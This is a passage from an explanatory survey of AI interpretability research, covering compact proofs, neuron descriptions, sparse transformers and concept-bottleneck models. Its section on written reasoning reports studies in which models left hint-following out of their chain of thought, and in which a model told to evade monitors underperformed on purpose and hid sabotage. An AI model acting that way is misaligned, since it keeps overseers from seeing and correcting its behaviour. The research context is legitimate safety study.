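A proof here is a program that calculates a percentage from the network's weights, together with a mathematical argument that this percentage cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The shortest states that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network.

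One shortcut is to check only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Instead of 12, 7, 40, 30, the program checks simpler inputs such as 12, 12, 40, 30 and 7, 7, 40, 30. If the network gets all the simpler versions right, it must also get the original right, because a mixture of 12 and 7 can't interfere with its answer more than the worse of the two would alone. This leaves a few hundred thousand cases instead of 16.8 million.

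Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. Since small numbers get little attention, a proof can lump together all the numbers well below the largest and assume that the most troublesome of them is always present. It can also treat attention as depending only on a number's size. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| What the proof does | Operations (about) | Guaranteed accuracy |
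|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also lumps much smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also reduces attention to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on what that leaves out | 4 million | 28.4% |

The network is the same in every row. At 70.2%, the proof fails to establish that the network is right on nearly 30% of the inputs, although the network gets almost all of them right. The last two proofs don't save any computation at this model size. Gross and colleagues designed the approximation of attention to avoid calculations that take a lot of compute in larger models.

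Some of the loss came from clumsy reasoning, which better mathematics could repair. Suppose a calculation adds two terms that depend on the same number. If the number is 1, the terms are 10 and 0, and if it is 2, they are 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but a program that takes the lowest value of each term separately gets 0 and 0, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by rearranging their sums, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

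The guarantee also depended on how well the explanation fitted each network. When attention came closer to depending on size alone, proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 framework for judging such work, recommends compact proofs partly because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

### Structureless noise

The networks' attention calculation multiplies several tables of weights together. In the combined table, the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so leaving out the rest changes the result little. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately, they had to allow in the proof for the leftover errors, which they call structureless noise, combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than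 the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless.

If 10,000 unrelated errors of 0.01 each are equally likely to be positive or negative, their total will typically be about 1, because most cancel. If they all had the same sign, the total would be 100. A proof must allow for 100 unless someone can show why the errors mostly cancel, and there may be no short way to do so. Physicists can leave the forces between molecules out of the gas law because they know how to estimate the effect of omitting them. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no comparably short account of what an explanation leaves out.

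This makes compact proofs a harsh test, which partly explains the low figures. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" is a correct and useful description of these networks, whether or not it supports a guarantee above 70%. But someone who wanted to rule out rare failures would need to know about those leftovers, which the description leaves out.

### From toy networks to language models

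The method has already helped to compare rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine mathematical operations, such as rotations and reflections of a shape. The paper argues that earlier explanations of these networks were incomplete, and its own explanation gave stronger guarantees from shorter proofs than they did.

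*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found a gap in some of the field's best-known work, which studies networks that learn clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2. Earlier researchers had either described the overall method but treated the MLP as a black box, or listed the MLP's output for every input. Such a list is as long as the behaviour it describes, so it compresses nothing, like the loan program with 16 rows. The paper instead explains the MLP's neurons as approximating an integral by adding up strips of area.

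Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand, which would be impractical for a large model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate the proofs with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to describe many layers at once. In a test on a small network that writes simple English stories, the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model, but the method did give some guarantee within a single MLP layer.

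Much of the error arises because the explanation treats features separately while the model's neurons combine them. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only about 30% of the total strength of the features there. Penalising this mixing during training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, and to 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction error.

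They also tried keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer. An ordinary crosscoder then retained about 10% of the performance it had with all its features, while one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. Part of the performance loss that seemed to come from simplicity therefore came from how researchers had trained the crosscoder, and was avoidable.

### Where a simplified network stops matching

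An explanation can also be accurate on familiar data but fail on new data. Friedman and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers on two tasks, completing computer code and completing strings of nested brackets, where the model has to remember which bracket to close next.

They then simplified the models' internal activity using common methods for making it readable, such as keeping only the few directions in which it varies most or sorting it into a small number of groups. Finally, they ran the simplified versions and compared them with the originals, both on data like the training data and on data that differed systematically, such as more deeply nested brackets or unfamiliar programming languages.

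The simplified versions generally matched the originals better on familiar data than on new data. On the new data, a simplified version sometimes failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes did better. A reader could therefore underestimate or overestimate what a model can do.

Such a gap is likely because of how these methods determine what to keep. Suppose a network's activity varies in two directions, and 99% of the variation on the training data lies in the first. Dropping the second direction seems harmless, but if it separates very deep brackets from moderately deep ones, it may account for 40% of the variation on deeper strings, which the simplified version would lose. An analyst who checks only the original data won't notice. Similarly, the score of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network at the training hospitals didn't show how well it would do in Indiana.

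These were small models and controlled tasks, so large models may behave differently. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found a related weakness in five open language models, the largest with about two billion weights. They took the 20 strongest features in sparse autoencoders and transcoders and counted how many stayed the same after a rewording of the input that was intended to preserve its meaning.

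In the most damaging rewordings found, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 to 18 of the 20 features in place on average, depending on the model and the kind of replacement network. Rephrasing the whole sentence left about 5 to 14. In one example, the features for a request about growing a pathogen pointed to disease, but after a synonym replacement they pointed to workplace culture. A safety reviewer who relied on the features would have blocked the original request and approved the reworded one.

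Some of these changes in the explanations may be accurate, because a faithful explanation should change when the model computes something different. GPT-2, the oldest of the five models, predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word changes. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated a limit on how much each replacement network could differ from the original model across a neighbourhood of reworded inputs. The differences grew in later layers, arguably until the features could no longer be meaningfully interpreted.

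They then retrained the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to reduce the worst-case error. The guaranteed limit on that error fell by about 90%, and the number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14. The original explanation had therefore been longer and less accurate than it needed to be. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive rewording.

Their calculations start over at each layer because current methods can't follow a set of inputs through a whole language model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar mathematics to image networks and finds circuits that provably agree with the full network across a continuous range of inputs. The guarantee holds only within that range, but the reader knows the range's limits.

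### Describing a neuron in words

The activation of a feature or a neuron is a number, so someone has to describe what it stands for. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions for all 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron and asked what the passages had in common. Then they gave a second copy of GPT-4 only the description and asked it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other passages. They scored the description by how closely these predictions followed the real activations.

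Most descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect match, but they covered well under 1% of the neurons. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing skill wasn't the only problem. Many of the neurons responded to several unrelated things, and a short phrase can't cover them all.

Even a high score can be misleading if the test relies on passages where the neuron is very active. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 words in a collection of text, 600 of them about dogs and 400 in Portuguese, and its strongest responses are all to words about dogs. The description "words about dogs" would fit the strongest examples perfectly. But if the collection contains 2,000 words about dogs, the neuron is inactive on 1,400 of them, so the description is right for only 30% of the words it covers. It also misses the Portuguese words, which make up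 40% of the words that activate the neuron.

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues checked for both kinds of mistake in the descriptions that had scored best in OpenAI's test. They tested whether each neuron was active on all the words its description covered, and only on those, and found high error rates. They also found that changing the neurons' activity had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts described. A description can therefore be roughly right about when a neuron is active without showing what the model uses it for.

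Researchers have since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are often easier to describe. They have also adopted other tests, including one in which they give a language model a feature's description and a mix of passages, then ask it which passages activate the feature. This checks for both false matches and missed ones.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The most readable explanation a language model gives for an answer is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. People can read this text without decoding any activations, and it is often several pages long. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether the text reveals what influenced the answer.

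The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an option, or an answer hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space.

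In a second experiment, closer to a safety problem, the researchers trained a model in settings where hints pointed to wrong answers and the training rewarded those answers. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time. In five of the six settings, this appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed nearly every instance.

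Following a hint takes very little work, so a model may not need to write anything down to do it. But in a task with many steps, the model may have to use its own text to keep track of them. Written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to long plans than to quick influences, such as a hint or a bias triggered by an applicant's name.

OpenAI reads its models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour, but has found that this is becoming less reliable. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as calling the change in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

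Some of it could have an innocent explanation, since OpenAI also found that Astra misbehaved less, which would leave less to confess. But in tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage that OpenAI had requested.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from models following instructions to hide, and that it saw no sign of reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the results with hints. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

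A model's written reasoning can therefore fail as an explanation in a different way from the proofs and simplified networks above. With those, a person or a program chooses what to leave out, and a researcher can often measure the effect. The model produces its own written reasoning, and training can change what that reasoning includes without making the text look any less complete.

### Why a good short explanation can be hard to find

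A poor explanation might mean only that nobody has searched hard enough for a better one. Computer scientists have studied how much work that search can take. Suppose a model has 30 yes/no inputs, and someone wants to explain one of its decisions by finding five inputs whose values guarantee that decision, whatever the other 25 are. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five inputs, and each leaves about 34 million combinations of the others, so checking every possibility would take up to about 5 trillion runs of the model.

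Bassan and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under standard assumptions, no method can always avoid this kind of explosion. For a linear model, finding the smallest set of inputs that settles every decision is harder than finding the smallest set for one decision, but for neural networks and decision trees it is easier. The shortest possible explanation can therefore be hard to find even for a readable kind of model.

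Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for circuits in 2025. Finding the smallest circuit for a behaviour is intractable in many versions of the problem, and in some versions even finding an approximate answer is intractable. They also identified easier goals, such as finding a circuit that contains at least one essential part but may include unnecessary ones.

All these proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks could be easier. The proofs also rely on a particular definition of a good explanation, usually the smallest set of parts that guarantees some behaviour. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) define quality more flexibly, treating the search as a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. The proofs also don't show whether a person could read the smallest explanation once a computer had found it.

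### Explanations that no person needs to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, proposes giving up on readability. It supported the work on compact proofs, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs will never work for large networks because they must rule out every accidental interaction between the parts. ARC wants to assume instead that the parts don't interact in any special way unless someone has pointed out that they do.

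Mathematicians already reason like this informally. They estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros because the digits show no known pattern, though nobody has proved it. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when somebody finds more structure. For the Max-of-K networks, ARC's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs were.

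ARC also needs a way to tell good heuristic explanations from bad ones, and it suggests counting surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads is worth one bit. The total for an explanation is

surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains once one accepts it

ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates that takes eight yes/no inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. If each output were treated as a coin toss, the outputs would carry 256 bits of surprise. But the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Including this fact in the explanation adds one bit and reduces the surprise of the outputs to about 106 bits, for a total of about 107.

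One half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the other, so one of them must be true and the OR gate always outputs "true". This explanation takes 23 bits to state and leaves no surprise, which makes it by far the best. By the same measure, a lookup table is a good explanation if no alternative takes fewer bits in total.

A person can follow the explanation of that circuit, but ARC doesn't expect people to be able to follow explanations of large networks. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggests a limit of 175 billion parameters for an explanation of one behaviour of GPT-3, which is as many as the model itself has. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation may be as incomprehensible to people as the network. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate something people care about, such as how often the network will do something catastrophic.

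An explanation could help with failures too rare for tests to find. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are met, each with a probability of one in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. An algorithm could estimate the three separate probabilities from about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions actually tend to occur together, the estimate could be far too low.

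ARC's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running the network. For wide networks, the estimate is more accurate than one from sampling. These networks had random weights, so they hadn't learned anything that needed explaining. Trained networks are harder because their behaviour depends on structure that someone would have to find.

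A researcher who worked at ARC until January 2025 set out the main objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some facts about a model have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is what people write, and this has to be taken as given. But if an explanation can take some facts as given, it might also take as given that "the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to". That statement would also be true of a model that was only pretending to behave well, so the explanation would miss the pretense it was supposed to reveal. ARC would need a principled way to decide which facts require explaining, and the researcher didn't think it had one.

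In a 2026 reply, someone who had since returned to ARC said that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside the network and to accept unexplained facts only about the network's input data. It would also prefer these facts to be simple, such as "Obama follows Barack." A search for simple facts shouldn't produce "this model always behaves well," because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

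This answers the objection in principle but, according to the reply itself, makes the goal much more ambitious. A problem also remains when a model hands its work to people or to another AI system, since explaining the first model won't show whether the second can be trusted. ARC plans to start with networks in settings that don't depend on outside data, such as running computer code, and expects that if the approach fails, it will probably fail there.

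## Can a language model be built sparse enough to read?

ARC would let computers use explanations that no person can follow. A group at OpenAI led by Leo Gao has instead tried training a language model with so few connections that people can read them. This extends Rudin's idea of interpretability by design to language, but limits the number of non-zero weights rather than the number of rules or input variables.

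### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small, sparse transformers on Python code. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in the sparse models has only a few dozen connections.

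The method's main change to normal training is that, after each update, the program keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. The network starts dense, and the program gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, so having this few favors keeping each feature in one place.

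Gao and colleagues made an exception to sparsity for a dense table of which token tends to follow which. The table has millions of entries, but anyone can look one up and see what it means. Including the table also leaves the model's scarce weights free for harder patterns.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the part of a network that does a task, they attached an on/off switch to every node. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which the network's parts pass numbers to each other. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and sets the switches to minimise

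task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

As in CORELS, λ sets the penalty for size. Switching a node off means fixing its activation at its average over the training text. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, the same loss as giving the right answer a probability of 86% every time.

The circuit also has to be both sufficient and necessary for the task. It is sufficient if the network can still do the task with every node outside the circuit switched off, and necessary if the network fails when only the circuit's nodes are switched off. On average, the circuits in these sparse networks met both conditions.

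### How one network closes a quotation

Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. After `print("hello`, for example, the network should predict a double mark. It does this in four steps:

1. The opening token puts numbers into the network's channels that depend on whether the mark is single or double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those channels. One, the detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
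3. At the point where the text should close, an attention component in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark.
4. It copies the classifier's value from there. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

Here is an example of the third and fourth steps, using invented numbers. The attention a token receives is proportional to e raised to its score. If the opening mark scores 5 and nine other tokens score 0, the mark receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or about 94% of the attention. If the classifier is +1 at a double mark, −1 at a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the component outputs +0.94 for a double mark or −0.94 for a single one, and the sign determines the answer.

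The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges (non-zero weights that connect two nodes). Its main components have 41 edges in all, so 32 play no part in this task.

The description simplifies slightly by treating the signal that starts the search in step 3 as a constant, although it varies a little in the network. Gao and colleagues found that, on ordinary code, replacing the signal with a constant did about 18% as much damage as removing it, and both effects were tiny.

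### Predicting a mistake from the circuit

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method should make mistakes on long lists, because a long nested list can have the same average as a short flat one. For example, two opening brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, and so does one among 10.

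Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole network, with every node switched on, and it did fail on long nested lists, as did dense networks of similar ability. They also made the whole network close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the pruned circuit's accuracy, because the explanation correctly predicted something surprising about the complete network.

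The short account leaves out another 59 channels and neurons, which the researchers judged redundant after some checks. They could only partly explain a third task, tracking whether a variable holds text or a set. They had picked these three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

### What sparse weights cost

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicted code equally well. The comparison does not control for the resources each network needed to reach that performance.

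For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed improves the predictions and shrinks the circuits. One reason is that a larger network allows more wiring patterns. There are 20 ways to pick three connections out of six, but 34,220 ways to pick three out of 60.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense ones of similar ability. Skipping the zeros in a sparse network reduces the number of operations but makes each one slower, because graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on other work. Gao and colleagues think better software could narrow the gap, but they doubt that sparse networks will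 ever match the most capable dense models.

Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as unsolved in 2026. Gao's group would like to build a series of sparse models up to GPT-3's level of ability, then look for the same patterns in larger dense models. A comment on *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need to train a special model as a drawback that Gao's group accepts because it makes the circuits so clean.

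### Connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one

Most people want explanations of models already in use, which are dense. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse network alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" at every stage that translate each network's activations into the other's. A researcher can find a meaningful channel in the sparse network, change it, and use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense network.

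They tried this with the channel for quotation mark type. The dense network was reading text that opened with a double mark, and the change made it much more likely to predict a single one. A similar change had a weaker effect on a second task, predicting whether a line of code ends with a colon. So the sparse network had captured something the dense one uses, at least for these two tasks in a four-layer model.

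In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a table of weights from a finished model as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros, without training a second network. Each step between the two tables then has only a few connections, and a researcher can switch it off separately. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 Small, after some retraining to stop errors from building up. They replaced only one table in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights.

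Both methods lose the main advantage of interpretability by design, because the readable version is again an approximation of the model people use. Someone therefore has to find out where the two differ.

### Whether the small circuits are real

A sparse network's weights are part of the network itself, not the invention of a second model. But a pruned circuit includes only part of the network, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) showed that this selection can mislead. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as Gao and colleagues had found, although on one of three tasks only some of them did.

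Drori then pruned a network for the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a clause with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The network had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have created it by choosing which nodes to switch off.

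In another test, the network had to complete sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged…" with "him", which refers to Leo. Drori pruned it using only pairs of a man and a woman. A circuit can complete those sentences correctly by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but this shortcut fails when both people are men or both are women. In such cases, the full network gave the right word an average probability of 0.81, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits were, and gave the right word almost no probability.

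A commenter on Drori's post suggested how pruning can discard nodes that matter. Suppose three nodes contribute +4, −4 and +1 to an answer. Switching off the first two together leaves the total unchanged, so they look irrelevant even though each has a large effect. The commenter recommends switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets instead, which would expose nodes whose effects cancel each other.

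Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, and acknowledges making the problem worse by setting pruned nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average value. But Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fall short of stricter tests. One such test replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with a value from another text, and in their early attempts it was much harder to pass. Their necessity test shows that the network needs certain nodes, but not that those nodes play the same role in the pruned circuit as in the full network. Drori found nodes whose roles differed between the two.

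### Explaining weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study when a single weight matters across ordinary text, without pruning the network for a task. They set the weight to zero, find the places in the text where the network's predictions change most, and show these to a language model. The language model writes a short Python function to describe them, such as one that checks whether the current token is a digit. They collect about 100 candidate descriptions for each weight and keep the best.

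The first check restores the weight only where the description applies and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with it partly restored) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The second check, called the inverse, restores the weight everywhere the description does not apply, which should lower the loss very little. Suppose a weight is described as mattering at digits, and removing it raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only at digits lowers the loss to 2.3401, a recovery of 90%, while restoring it everywhere except at digits lowers the loss to 2.3409, an inverse of 10%. A description passes if recovery is at least 75%, the inverse is at most 25%, and the description applies to no more than half of the text. Without the second check and the limit on coverage, the description "always" would pass for every weight.

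These are the shares of non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The strict test counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples is reliably high. The 12 to 31% range for the sparse models in the paper's abstract matches none of these columns, so 9.6% and 15.0% are the safer figures. The sparse models clearly do better, and the gap between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share the same design.

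Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of a sparse model's weights are interpretable if one counts the zeros, which need no explanation. This is true but not very reassuring, because the network's behaviour depends on the non-zero weights. If 10 of 1,000 weights are non-zero and 15% of those 10 pass, the explained share is 99.15%, even though 85% of the non-zero weights remain unexplained.

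A passing description also identifies when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it does. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights. The descriptions suggest that some of these weights matter for one-digit numbers, some for two-digit and some for three-digit. This is more detailed than the label "detects digits", but a reader would still have to work out how the nine weights combine.

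### Eighty-three years of reading

At one weight a minute, a person would need about 167,000 hours to understand ten million non-zero weights, or 83 working years of 2,000 hours each. Even that rate is optimistic, since Gao's group spent about a day on the quotation circuit's nine edges, or nearly an hour on each. At their rate, ten million weights would take roughly 4,400 working years.

Eighty-three people could finish the faster version in a year, but each would have read only about 1% of the model, and they would then have to combine what they knew. If every neuron passes its output to 20 others, a signal can take 20⁸, or about 26 billion, routes through eight layers. A bias could come from thousands of small weights along these routes, none of which looks objectionable alone. Rudin's standard applies to the whole model, so making each part readable isn't necessarily enough to meet it.

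Using a language model to read the weights removes most of the labour. It also requires little trust in the language model that writes the descriptions, since anyone can run its Python function and repeat the two checks. But people must trust the text used for checking. If a weight matters only after a rare phrase that isn't in that text, the checks can't detect its effect.

Failures to find a description are harder to interpret because they can depend on the language model used and the form of description allowed. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated their test with four language models, the pass rates differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models found more descriptions. One weight helps the network avoid closing a quotation too early. No description based on the current token alone worked, but one that could use the previous eight tokens passed easily.

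An auditor would probably want a conclusion about the whole network, such as "nothing here responds to an applicant's race". No one has an equally simple way to check that. The auditor would have to trust that the language model, itself a black box, had examined every relevant combination of weights.

### Few active neurons instead of few weights

Explaining a single prediction requires reading only the parts of the model that were active. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) directly limits how many neurons can be active. Its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 MLP neurons in each layer, but only eight per layer can be active for any token, or 40 in total.

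They had a language model describe 100 of these neurons and then use each description to guess which passages activated the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted stories equally well and 50% for random guessing. The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons, so readability again made the model less efficient, though on this small scale the loss looks far smaller than with sparse weights.

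Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons are enough to produce 95% of that probability. Some respond to words such as "something", some to a character being hungry, and the last few promote verbs and then "eat" itself. With those eleven switched off, the rest of the network still produces about 20% of the original probability. In 14 of 15 further examples, no more than 50 neurons were needed.

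These circuits include only MLP neurons, so, like the traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku, they don't explain attention. The neurons' weights are also dense. A reader can learn which 40 neurons were active and roughly what each responds to, but each neuron still reads from and writes to as many as 256 channels.

Such a model can also be used to test tools meant for networks that nobody can read. Korznikov and colleagues know which neurons their model uses, so they could check whether other methods find them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, a transcoder's features scored 0.71 on average and a sparse autoencoder's scored 0.47.

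### Passing through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model fixes the meanings of its concepts in advance, whereas the models above leave people to work out what each part means. It scores the input on named concepts, such as "weak plot" or "good acting" for a film review, then usually takes a weighted sum of the scores to reach an answer. A reader can see how much each concept contributed.

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) turned ordinary language models into classifiers of this kind. They asked ChatGPT for concepts that would suggest each possible answer, 208 in all for film reviews. A separate program scored how closely each training text matched each concept, and the language model learned to reproduce those scores. A weighted sum of the scores then determines the answer, with a penalty in training that pushes most of the weights to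 zero.

At first the classifiers did worse than an ordinary fine-tuned model, but a correction to the concept scores removed almost all of the gap:

| Task | Ordinary model | Concepts, uncorrected | Concepts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| News topics (AG News) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

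The correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to an answer other than the correct one, so if a negative review praises the acting, the network learns that "good acting" is absent. Sun and colleagues regard this as removing errors, and it probably does remove many, but it also trains the concept scores to reflect the final answer. An explanation such as "negative, because of the weak plot" could then partly mean that the network had already classified the review as negative.

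The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a strict bottleneck, which limits the model to a fixed list of named concepts, can also discard information that the task needs, so some designers add a second channel for whatever the list leaves out. This usually improves accuracy, but it also lets the model use information that the explanation doesn't name.

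The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. Guide Labs calls it the first inherently interpretable language model in its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. Steerling then learned to send its output through those concepts and an extra channel for unnamed information.

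The score of each possible next token is the exact sum of these contributions. If "contract" scores 8, for example, a concept for legal language might contribute 5, a concept for business 1, and the unnamed part 2. A user can weaken the legal concept and see the output change without retraining the model.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that the named concepts lowered performance by a small amount that stayed the same as they trained larger models, and that larger models relied more on these concepts. These are the developer's own results, but they are the best evidence yet that this kind of readability needn't reduce performance more as models get larger.

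The exact sum explains only the last step. A full transformer computes the concept scores, and nobody can follow how it decides that a passage calls for legal language. Rudin has accepted a similar arrangement for images in ProtoPNet. By that looser standard, Sun and colleagues' classifiers might qualify if people confirmed that the concept scores meant what their names suggest. Steerling is further from qualifying because part of each score can come from the unnamed channel. Rudin has also set no standard for Steerling to meet, since she thinks nobody yet knows what would count as an interpretable large language model.

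### Using a large model to build a small one

Many uses of language models don't require them to write anything. A hospital, for example, may only want to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) proposes readable models for such tasks. These models, called Aug-imodels, use a large language model during training but not afterwards.

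In the additive version, the language model turns each word or short phrase into a list of numbers, without seeing the rest of the text. The researchers add up the lists for all the phrases in a text and fit a linear model to the totals. Since a phrase always has the same list, the linear model always gives it the same number of points:

score = b + s(phrase 1) + s(phrase 2) + …

Each phrase's points can be stored in a table, after which the language model is no longer needed. If "chest pain" is worth 3 points, "since yesterday" 0.5 and "repeat prescription" −2, a nurse can check why a message scored as urgent by adding up its phrases. The language model is used to identify phrases with similar meanings, so that a rare phrase can get sensible points from few examples. A second version builds a decision tree and uses the language model to expand each question, so that a branch about "pain"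 also covers "ache" and "soreness".

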